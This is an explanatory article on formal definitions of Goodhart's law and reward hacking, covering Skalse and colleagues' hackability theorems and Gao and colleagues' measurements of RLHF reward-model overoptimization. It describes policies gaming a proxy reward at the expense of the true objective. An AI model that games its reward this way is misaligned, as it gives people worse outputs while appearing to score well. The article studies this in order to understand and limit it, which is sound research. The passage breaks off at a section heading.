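# Formal definitions of Goodhart's law and reward hacking in research on RLHF overoptimization

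## What does RLHF optimise, and what counts as adopting a definition?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Because no one can write down a formula for a good answer, developers collect comparisons between answers, train a second model to predict which answer a person would pick, and adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. That score only approximates what people want. When training optimises the score too far, it keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking, and most treat it as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

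By the end of 2022, alignment researchers had written formal accounts of Goodhart's law and reward hacking. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant listed four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in 2018. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues called two reward functions a hackable pair when some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. It is less clear how far research on RLHF overoptimization builds on either account. To find out, we need to relate the definitions to the experiments, which describe training in slightly different mathematical terms, and decide what counts as using a definition.

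### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF treats a language model as a policy π, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. Training starts from the reference policy π_ref, a model that developers have already taught to follow instructions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts this instruction training as the first of three steps in a recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022.

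The second step produces the reward. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. To turn picks into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response a hidden score r(x, y) and makes the chance of a pick depend only on the gap between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A response that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores 2 higher has an 88% chance. Developers then modify a language model to output a single number and train it to maximise the probability, under the formula, of the choices people made. The result is a reward model r̂(x, y), and its score is the proxy reward. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the zero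 point of a proxy reward is arbitrary.

The true reward is whatever the designer wants to be high, and normally no one observes it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) attribute the difficulty to the gap between the true reward and the learned one in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (which shares its main title with Lambert's book). They argue that the error that matters is on the responses optimisation selects, and that average accuracy on the labelled comparisons can hide it. A reward model may predict held-out human choices well but be badly wrong about responses that nobody labelled because the reference policy rarely produced them.

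In the third step the developers optimise the policy against the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the start:

maximise over π: E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is over prompts from a training set and responses drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the same prompts and responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π gives more probability to responses that π_ref rarely gives. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include a penalty of this kind.

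This problem has an exact solution:

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. For any policy π and a given prompt x, the objective equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when π equals π_β, so π_β is the solution.

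The coefficient β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, π_ref. Suppose π_ref gives response A 1% of the time and response B 99% of the time, and the reward model scores A five points higher. With β = 5, the optimal policy gives A about 2.7% of the time. With β = 1 that becomes 60%, and with β = 0.5 it is over 99%. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from π_ref, but the calculation doesn't depend on whether A is in fact the better response. If a response has zero probability under π_ref, the optimal policy also gives it zero probability, however high its score.

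Developers cannot compute π_β directly for a real language model, since Z(x) sums over every possible text. They approximate it with a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization, and a training run may stop well short of the optimum. So a theorem about π_β may not apply to the policy measured in a training run.

### Best-of-n

There is a way to optimise the proxy reward without changing the model at all: draw n responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this "best-of-n" procedure alongside reinforcement learning. For its distance from the reference policy they used a formula that they credit to earlier work by Stiennon and colleagues:

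KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 16 this is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). At n = 1,000 it is only about 5.9 nats.

The reward does not appear in the formula because best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses. If each response's score is replaced with its percentile u under the reference policy, then u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single random draw. The highest of n draws has density n · u^(n−1), and the average of log(n · u^(n−1)) under that density is log n − (n − 1)/n. In the example with responses A and B, best-of-16 returns A about 15% of the time whether A scores five points higher than B or five hundred, whereas the KL-penalised policy is very sensitive to the size of that difference.

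This argument assumes that percentiles spread evenly, which is true only if no single response is likely. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula, which much of the literature had treated as an equality, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, so the true divergence can never exceed log 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also proved that if no response has a reference probability above δ, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 that is 480δ, which is negligible for free-form answers of any length but can be serious for a yes-or-no question.

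### Many steps or one

Skalse and colleagues state their definition for a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the probability of each next state after an action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy's return is its expected discounted sum of rewards.

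It helps to describe a policy by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure does this, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write it as

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E_π[ Σ_t γ^t · 1{s_t = s and a_t = a} ]

where the indicator 1{…} equals one if the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and zero otherwise. With γ = 0.9 the first step carries a weight of 0.1, the next 0.09, the one after that 0.081, and the weights sum to one. The return, scaled by the same factor 1 − γ, is then a plain weighted average:

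J(π, R) = Σ μ_π(s, a) · R(s, a)

Skalse and colleagues omit the factor 1 − γ and use discounted visit counts. This multiplies every return by the same constant, so the ranking of policies does not change. In both versions the return is linear in the occupancy measure, and much of the theory depends on this linearity.

Single-turn RLHF can be modelled as what reinforcement learning researchers call a contextual bandit, in which the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends after a single reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes both this view and a token-wise view, which treats each token as a separate action. *Back to Basics* (2024) points out that the environment is deterministic in the token-wise view, since adding a given token to a text always yields the same longer text, and that the reward model scores only the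 finished response, so the problem reduces to a bandit.

In the bandit case, the occupancy measure is the probability of the prompt times π(y | x). The KL divergence between two policies' occupancy measures therefore equals the penalty in the RLHF objective, averaged over prompts. Laidlaw and colleagues rely on this equivalence to apply their framework to RLHF. They expect the equivalence to fail for models that hold long conversations or call tools, because an early action then changes the model's later inputs.

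A bandit is a one-step MDP, so a definition that covers every finite MDP also covers single-turn RLHF, as long as responses have a maximum length. The difference in setting would not by itself have prevented research on language models from using the 2022 definition.

### Four terms that authors mix

Goodhart's law is the broadest and least exact of the terms in use. The economist Charles Goodhart's original remark, quoted by Lambert, was about statistical regularities that collapse when people use them for control. The familiar wording about measures and targets came later. Neither version mentions a policy or a reward function, so checking the law against a training run requires further definitions.

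Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the proxy reward and the true reward, and it exists before any optimisation starts. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define it as the proxy's failure to preserve the true reward's ranking of responses. By that definition practically every reward model is misspecified, since one pair in the wrong order is enough. Reward hacking, in the ordinary sense, occurs when optimisation shifts the policy towards behaviour with a high proxy reward and a poor true reward. Gao and colleagues use "overoptimization" to mean optimising so much that the true objective suffers, typically after initially improving.

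One of Lambert's examples separates misspecification, reward hacking and overoptimization. Some reward models give higher scores to responses that repeat certain rare tokens, an accident of how developers trained them. Such a model is misspecified as soon as it is trained. Hacking starts when the policy begins to produce the rare tokens because they raise its score, and overoptimization starts when further training lowers the true reward overall. Lambert stresses that none of this is overfitting. An overfitted model does poorly on new examples of the task it was trained on, while an overoptimized policy has become better at earning the proxy reward, which doesn't fully match the intended task.

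Published usage is much looser than this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts reward hacking, overoptimization and Goodhart's law under one heading and presents overoptimization as a form of Goodhart's law. Wang and colleagues list reward overoptimization, specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and reward tampering as synonyms or near relatives of reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues instead treat reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the process that generates its reward, as a special case of reward hacking. Lambert extends "over-optimization" to chatbots that are verbose or sycophantic, even where nobody has measured any hacking. An author's choice of term is therefore weak evidence of which definition, if any, they have in mind.

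### Four grades of use

A citation is better evidence than shared vocabulary that a paper has adopted a definition, but it does not show that the paper's results depend on that definition. A paper on overoptimization can relate to an earlier formal account in four ways.

A paper on reward hacking may not cite Skalse and colleagues' definition. Liu and colleagues devote a section to reward hacking and formalise it as decision-making with a misspecified reward, but they do not mention Skalse and colleagues there.

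A paper may cite a definition only in passing. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) spends about a sentence each on Manheim and Garrabrant, Skalse and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues, then turns to its own framework. Such a citation can misstate the definition without harming the paper. Wang and colleagues credit Skalse and colleagues with formalising reward hacking as the regime where optimising an imperfect proxy strictly lowers the expected true reward. The 2022 definition is weaker. It requires only that the true and proxy reward functions rank two policies in opposite orders, whether or not any optimiser would ever move from one to the other. The error doesn't affect Wang and colleagues' work because they use a different quantity, the difference between true and proxy reward on each response.

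A paper may use the earlier definition as a contrast. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the 2022 definition of an unhackable proxy is far too restrictive, and they offer a definition based on correlation instead. The 2022 definition influences their work by helping to set the problem they try to solve, but their theorems don't depend on it.

The highest grade of adoption is use in a definition or proof. A new definition contains the old one as a component or special case, or a step in a proof relies on a result about it. A paper meets this grade if removing the cited definition would leave the new statement meaningless or break its proof.

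## When is a proxy reward hackable in the formal sense?

To work out when a proxy reward is safe to optimise, Skalse and colleagues first asked when optimising it could lead to worse behaviour. By "optimising" they mean any search, such as gradient descent, that tends to move towards policies with a higher proxy return. Reinforcement learning is hard to predict. In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated running task learned to cartwheel and outscored earlier agents by so much that it broke the simulator. They therefore assume nothing about the path the search takes, and their definition covers every pair of policies in a given set.

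### Two definitions

Take an environment and a set Π of policies, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under the reward functions R₁ and R₂. The two reward functions are hackable relative to Π if Π contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. Both inequalities are strict, so a pair can be unhackable even if R₁ gives two policies different returns and R₂ gives them equal returns. The definition depends only on the order of the returns, so a reversal that lowers the true return by a thousandth of a point makes the pair hackable, just as a large one does.

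Some pairs of reward functions are unhackable for uninteresting reasons: the two are equivalent, or at least one is trivial. Two reward functions are equivalent on Π if they rank the policies in Π in the same order. A reward function is trivial on Π if it gives every policy in Π the same return, so it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from another reward function. Most of the paper is about whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

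The relation is symmetric, since swapping π and π′ turns the condition on (R₁, R₂) into the condition on (R₂, R₁). This is odd for a definition that starts by distinguishing a proxy from a true reward. Skalse and colleagues considered counting only sequences of policies along which the proxy return rises, but the definition would be equivalent, because two policies already form such a sequence.

Unhackability is not transitive. A constant reward function is unhackable with respect to every other, so if the relation were transitive, any two reward functions would be unhackable with respect to each other. A designer who links a proxy to the true reward through a chain of intermediate rewards therefore can't show that the proxy is safe by checking only that each reward is unhackable with respect to the next.

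The second definition describes a proxy that leaves out detail. R₂ is a simplification of R₁ relative to Π if, for all π and π′ in Π,

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) implies J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π′), and J₁(π) = J₁(π′) implies J₂(π) = J₂(π′)

and if at least one pair of policies has equal returns under R₂ but different returns under R₁. A simplification may merge policies that the true reward separates, but it may not separate policies that the true reward ties. Every simplification is unhackable with respect to the original, and the definition is asymmetric, as one would expect of a proxy and its target.

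### A robot with three rooms

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies, and a policy's return is the sum of the rewards for those rooms. The table gives each policy's return under the example's five reward functions, with the rewards listed in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

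| Rooms cleaned | [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | [1, 0, 0] | [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1.5, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

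Suppose first that the owner cares equally about all the rooms, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. The proxy [1, 1, 0] omits the kitchen and is unhackable. To increase its proxy return, the robot must clean at least one more room out of the attic and bedroom. The most it can give up in exchange is the kitchen, so the true return never falls. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2. This is the only reversal among the 28 pairs of policies, but a single reversal is enough to make a proxy hackable.

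Now suppose the rooms differ in value and the proxy [1, 1, 1] ignores the differences. With a true reward of [1, 1.5, 2], the pair is unhackable because any two rooms together are worth more than any single room. With [1, 1.5, 3], the pair is hackable, again because of a single reversal. The kitchen alone is worth 3 and the attic and bedroom together are worth 2.5, but their proxy returns are 1 and 2.

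As a rule of thumb, "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" says that a proxy can safely omit details if together they matter less than any one detail it keeps. For its cleaning-robot example, the paper finds no simple test that would replace comparing the sets of rooms.

Unhackable proxies aren't always simplifications. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification of [1, 1, 1], because the attic and the kitchen have equal value under the true reward but different values under the proxy. The proxy [1, 1, 1] is a simplification of [1, 1.5, 2], under which all eight returns are different.

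### Why randomised policies change the answer

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is safe if the robot must follow one of the eight fixed plans, but hackable if it may also randomise. If the robot always cleans the kitchen, its proxy return is 0 and its true return is 1. If it cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing, its return is 0.6 under both rewards. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Language models assign probabilities to responses, so the randomised case is the relevant one for RLHF.

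By Theorem 1 of the paper, in any finite MDP, if a policy set contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on that policy set are equivalent on it. A policy set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy close enough to it.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Take one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C. Each policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are the policies that always give A, always give B or always give C. Let the true rewards be 0, 1 and 2 and the proxy rewards 0, 1 and 1, as if the reward model gave good and excellent responses the same score. The return is linear in the probabilities, so policies with the same return lie on a straight line. For the proxy, these lines are parallel to the side between B and C. For the true reward, they are parallel to the line from corner B to the midpoint of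 the side between A and C.

Lines from the two families cross at every policy inside the triangle and divide the area around it into four wedges. Both returns rise in one wedge and both fall in the opposite one. In each of the other two, one return rises and the other falls. Adding 0.03 to the probability of B, while taking 0.02 from C and 0.01 from A, moves the policy into one of these two wedges, raising the proxy return by 0.01 and lowering the true return by 0.01. The same step has this effect from any starting policy that gives A a probability of at least 0.01 and C at least 0.02.

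The bad wedge disappears only if the two families of lines coincide. When they do, the reward functions are equivalent if the two returns rise in the same direction, but if they rise in opposite directions, every improvement in one return reduces the other. A constant reward function has no such lines, so the theorem excludes trivial rewards.

For environments with many steps, the proof replaces the triangle with the space of occupancy measures, where the return is again linear. The proof also needs an open set of policies to produce an open set of occupancy measures, because otherwise there might be no room to step into the wedge. Every policy in an open set gives each action positive probability, so it visits every state. Dividing the visit count of a state and action by the total visits to that state then gives the policy's probability for that action. Different policies in the open set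 therefore have different visit counts, and a standard result in topology then implies that their occupancy measures form an open set.

If any two policies in the set have equal returns under R₁, however far apart they are, we can shrink the difference between their occupancy measures until a copy of it fits inside the open region. By linearity, the endpoints of this copy also have equal returns under R₁. The surfaces of equal return for R₁ and R₂ must coincide in that region, since crossing would create a bad wedge, so the endpoints have equal returns under R₂ too. Scaling the difference back up shows, again by linearity, that the original policies tie under R₂. The two reward functions therefore tie exactly the same policies, and since there are no reversals, they order all the policies alike.

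This depends on expected return being linear. Arbitrary functions can be unhackable in interesting ways, as Skalse points out in a later summary for the Alignment Forum, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*. He gives the example of tanh(x) and ReLU(x), two functions used in machine learning. tanh(x) rises everywhere, while ReLU(x) is zero for negative x and rises after that, so they never put two numbers in strictly opposite orders. Expected return cannot behave like ReLU, because a linear function cannot be flat in one region and rise in another.

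Narrowing the policy set usually doesn't make a proxy unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that the theorem still applies to policies whose return is within some margin ε of the best, and to nearly deterministic policies. Skalse's summary adds policies sufficiently close to a given base policy. The KL penalty in RLHF keeps policies in such a neighbourhood. If the reference policy gives every response some probability, the set of policies within any fixed positive KL divergence of it contains an open set, so the theorem applies there too. A tight KL limit bounds how much true reward a policy can lose, but it cannot make an inexact proxy unhackable.

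A particular training method may be able to produce only a much smaller set of policies. The solutions of the KL-penalised objective form a curve, with one policy for each β, and a curve in a triangle contains no open set. In the three-response example, stronger optimisation moves probability from A to B and C but leaves the ratio of B to C unchanged, since their proxy rewards are equal. Starting from equal probabilities, the true return rises steadily from 1 towards 1.5 as β falls to zero, so KL-penalised optimisation of this proxy never leads to overoptimization, even though the pair is hackable.

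### Finite policy sets and a missing condition

The opposite holds for finite policy sets, such as the robot's eight plans. As originally stated, Theorem 2 applies to any finite set Π that contains at least two policies with different visit counts. For every reward function R₁, there is then a non-trivial R₂ that is unhackable with respect to R₁ but not equivalent to it.

The proof gradually changes R₁ into −R₁, which reverses every strict ranking of two policies. Each of these rankings must pass through a tie along the way. At the first such tie, no ranking has reversed yet, so the reward function at that point is unhackable with respect to R₁. It is not equivalent to R₁, because it ties at least two policies that R₁ ranks strictly. The argument works if the path avoids reward functions that tie all policies.

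The original conditions do not guarantee such a path. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026), a paper on learned models of environments, shows that the theorem also needs visit counts that do not all lie on one line. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, so a policy is just the probability of A. Under any reward function, expected reward either rises with that probability, falls with it or stays constant. Two non-trivial reward functions must therefore be equivalent or exactly opposed, however many policies the set contains.

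If three policies have visit counts that are not on a line, the differences between those counts include at least two that are independent. A reward function is trivial only if it gives both a value of zero, so the path from R₁ to −R₁ can avoid the trivial reward functions. The rest of the original proof holds unchanged. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the correction minor and expect the extra condition to hold easily in practice.

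Skalse and colleagues take the same approach in their theorem on simplifications. They group policies with equal returns under R₁ and collect the differences between visit counts within each group. A simplification must preserve all these ties. They find that a non-trivial one exists exactly when the visit counts of the whole set vary in at least two independent directions beyond those spanned by the differences. One such direction would allow only a rescaling of R₁. Their corollary, that a non-trivial simplification exists whenever a set of two or more policies has no ties, needs the same correction as Theorem 2, because with exactly two policies the only possible tie makes the reward trivial.

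Their example has two states and two actions, both numbered 0 and 1, and each action leads to the state with the same number. The agent is equally likely to start in either state, and the discount factor is 0.5. Of the 24 strict orderings of the four deterministic policies, only 12 can be produced by a reward function. Suppose actions 0 and 1 give rewards of 0 and 3 in state 0, and 2 and 1 in state 1. The four policies have returns of 1, 1, 3 and 5. This reward function has no non-trivial simplification, because in this environment any further tie forces all four returns to be equal.

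Skalse's summary says that the unhackable rewards in Theorem 2 exist essentially because a slight change to R₁ can give a reward function that is almost the same on the finite set. He thinks the result is "unlikely to be very helpful in practice". Some infinite sets without an open subset also allow simplifications. One example in the 2022 paper is a set containing a policy A and all mixtures of two worse policies, B and C. A proxy can give B, C and all their mixtures the same value while still ranking A highest.

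### "Constant" in the abstract, "equivalent" in the theorem

The conference abstract of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) states a stronger result than the paper proves. It says that once a policy may randomise freely, a pair of rewards "can only be unhackable if one of them is constant", but the theorem also allows equivalent rewards. For example, if R₂ is twice R₁ plus three, no policy change can raise one return and lower the other, even when neither reward is constant. An earlier version of the abstract has the same wording, with "ungameable" for "unhackable". Skalse's summary correctly includes both exceptions.

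Taken literally, the abstract would make a perfect copy of the true reward hackable. For single-turn RLHF we can work out exactly which reward models escape. When every policy is available and neither reward is trivial, the learned reward r̂ is unhackable with respect to the true reward r exactly when

r̂(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0

for every prompt x that occurs and every response y. The offset b may differ between prompts, because the policy does not affect which prompts arrive and so cannot gain from it. This is convenient, since the Bradley–Terry model leaves b(x) undetermined too.

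Any other error makes the pair hackable, however small it is. For example, if the true rewards are again 0, 1 and 2 and the reward model gives 0, 1 and 2.001, then moving 0.20005 of probability away from B, with 0.1 going to C and the rest to A, raises the proxy return by 0.00005 and lowers the true return by 0.00005. That loss is too small to worry a developer, and the reward models developers train are less accurate than this one. In practice, every learned reward is therefore hackable, and the definition can't be used to distinguish a good reward model from a bad one.

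### How the authors read their result

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". They suggest using a reward model as an aid to learning a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. They also doubt that a reward function can specify a narrow task without risk to people's broader values, because the two rewards will be hackable if the narrow one is the proxy and the broad values are the true reward. The alternatives they list include imitation learning, reinforcement learning under constraints, and quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few per cent of options instead of taking the top one.

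The claim "cannot be safely optimized" is stronger than the theorem, which establishes only that a bad pair of policies exists. The authors acknowledge this gap in their discussion of limitations, where they write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They report that, up to then, reward hacking could usually be avoided in practice with some care. Their paper includes no training experiments, and its plot of a true reward that rises and then collapses is only an illustration.

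They also describe their definition as conservative and "arguably too strict", a judgement that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeats and that later critics develop into an objection. Their main concern is the definition's symmetry. A policy with a low proxy return and a very high true return makes a pair hackable, but often it does no harm. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it doesn't matter that the dishwashing reward undervalues that outcome. Simple policies of this kind are more worrying, because training may find them early, when the true return is still high, and then move away from them as the proxy return rises.

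The 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues counts any reversal, however small the loss or unlikely the policies, and they left weaker versions to future work. An approximate version would count a reversal only if the true returns differ by more than some ε. In the example with 2.001, no reversal can lower the true return by as much as 0.001, so the pair would count as safe with ε = 0.001. A probabilistic version would count the misordered policies, which requires an assumption about how likely optimisation is to encounter each one. They also call for research on when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation, since the definition doesn't consider the amount of optimisation.

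## Did the first measurements of overoptimization use the formal theory?

Skalse and colleagues posted their definition in September 2022 and left open how far a hackable proxy can be optimised before the true reward falls. A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published careful measurements of this effect, which had often been observed but was expensive to trace in detail. They used part of the existing theory and hoped their data would help others build theoretical models of Goodhart's law for neural networks.

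### A reward model in place of people

Tracing a full curve takes human judgements of many responses, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. For each pair of responses to a prompt, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and recorded the gold score throughout.

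The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, from October 2022, used proximal policy optimization and best-of-n. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law*, a post from April 2022, had already used KL divergence to measure how much optimisation a method applies. According to the post, reinforcement learning had typically reached about 10 nats in earlier projects before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to get that far. The October experiments went up to that n.

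One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, a small proxy model picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it picked an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Scores on single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also scores riddles imperfectly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. Their 2023 conference version adds that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization.

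### Two fitted curves

On average, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of KL(π ‖ π_ref), and set the reference policy's average gold score to zero. The fitted laws are

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Each method has its own α and β. In the best-of-n law, α is the initial gain in gold score per unit of d, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 4 nats and returns to zero at 16 nats.

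In the reinforcement learning law, α is the gold score at d = 1. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, so the paper says the law probably does not hold there. It reports trying forms with a finite slope, but one extrapolated worse and another needed an extra parameter.

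The best-of-n law has stronger support than the reinforcement learning law. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its advance predictions up to n = 60,000. They chose the form of the reinforcement learning law after seeing all the data, so extrapolation tested only its coefficients. They derived neither law from theory, and they found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

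The best-of-n distances are also inexact, because they come from the standard formula, which gives only an upper bound. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the formula as an upper bound.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β under both methods. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted proxies of every size. More training data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

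Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement in gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimise. A policy can move far from the reference policy without changing either reward, and a small, targeted change can substantially alter its behaviour.

### What the KL penalty did

Those reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In separate runs with penalties of various strengths, the penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance from its starting point, but the gold score there was the same as in an unpenalised run at that distance. Gao and colleagues compare the penalty's effect to early stopping.

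The proxy score, however, was higher with the penalty than without it at a given distance. Some advantage is expected in theory, because the exact solution of the penalised objective has the highest expected proxy reward of any policy at its KL divergence. In these runs, the extra proxy reward brought no extra gold reward. When Gao and colleagues presented the paper on a forum, a reader pointed out that the two procedures must therefore produce different policies that happen to have equal gold scores. One of the authors guessed that this was because a penalised run needs more training steps to cover the same distance. The authors also said they were less confident in this finding than in their others, because it was sensitive to training settings.

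### The four Goodhart effects

The OpenAI researchers interpreted their curves using the taxonomy in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The paper describes a regulator who cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and who keeps the states in which M exceeds some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between G and M collapse.

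Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If M equals G plus a random error, the states with the highest M tend to have large positive errors, so G is lower than M suggests. One of the paper's examples uses measured height as a metric for wind speed. The highest readings are partly due to measurement error, so the sites with those readings will be less windy than expected.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches states where the usual relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. For example, wind speed varies with height differently above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned below it fails higher up. The metric may also have been too simple from the start, like a straight line that fits a curve well only over a short range.

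Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's own action breaks the relationship. Someone may use a model of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, but enough windmills will change the wind there.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. In the paper's example, which may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

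The taxonomy is only partly formal. Manheim and Garrabrant give short equations for some variants, and causal diagrams or verbal descriptions for others. One equation adds a term G′ to the goal without defining it. They prove no theorems and give no way to measure how much of a failure is due to each effect. They also say that the effects often occur together, and that the same causal mistake can lead to different effects depending on whether the regulator selects among existing states or intervenes to change them.

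Later authors have used the labels loosely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies them to coding agents and defines regressional Goodhart as a correlation that degrades under optimisation pressure. That description better fits the 2018 paper's definition of extremal Goodhart, in which selection pressure makes a learned relationship collapse.

### The regressional identity

Gao and colleagues turned the regressional case into a formula. Let the true reward X and the noise Z be independent and normally distributed, and let the proxy reward be X̂ = X + Z. Then

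E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

To derive it, we can subtract the means so that X and Z both average zero, and let k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). Since X and Z are independent, the covariance of X with X̂ is Var(X). The covariance of X − kX̂ with X̂ is then Var(X) − k(Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so X − kX̂ averages zero for every value of X̂. The average of X among responses with proxy reward x̂ is therefore k · x̂.

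Suppose the true reward has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.25, so k = 0.8. Responses with a proxy reward of 3 have an average true reward of 2.4 and average noise of 0.6. Best-of-16 gives an average proxy reward of 1.97 and an average true reward of 1.58, while best-of-1,000 gives 3.62 and 2.90. The gap between them widens, but the true reward keeps rising because k is positive, though it rises more slowly when the proxy is noisier.

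The noise in this model puts some responses in the wrong order, so the two rewards are a hackable pair under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Even so, choosing by the proxy always helps on average. Garrabrant made the same point in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the forum post that the 2018 paper expands. He called regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of the four effects and advised still choosing the option with the highest proxy value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest to beat, because Bayesian estimation can correct for the noise.

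The identity therefore cannot explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. They concluded that either the noise violates their assumptions or other kinds of Goodhart effect are involved. Besides normal noise, they considered noise confined to a narrow range, for which the identity holds approximately. Very heavy-tailed noise fits neither case, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that it can cause the highest proxy values to correspond to lower true values.

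### Do the coefficients measure Goodhart effects?

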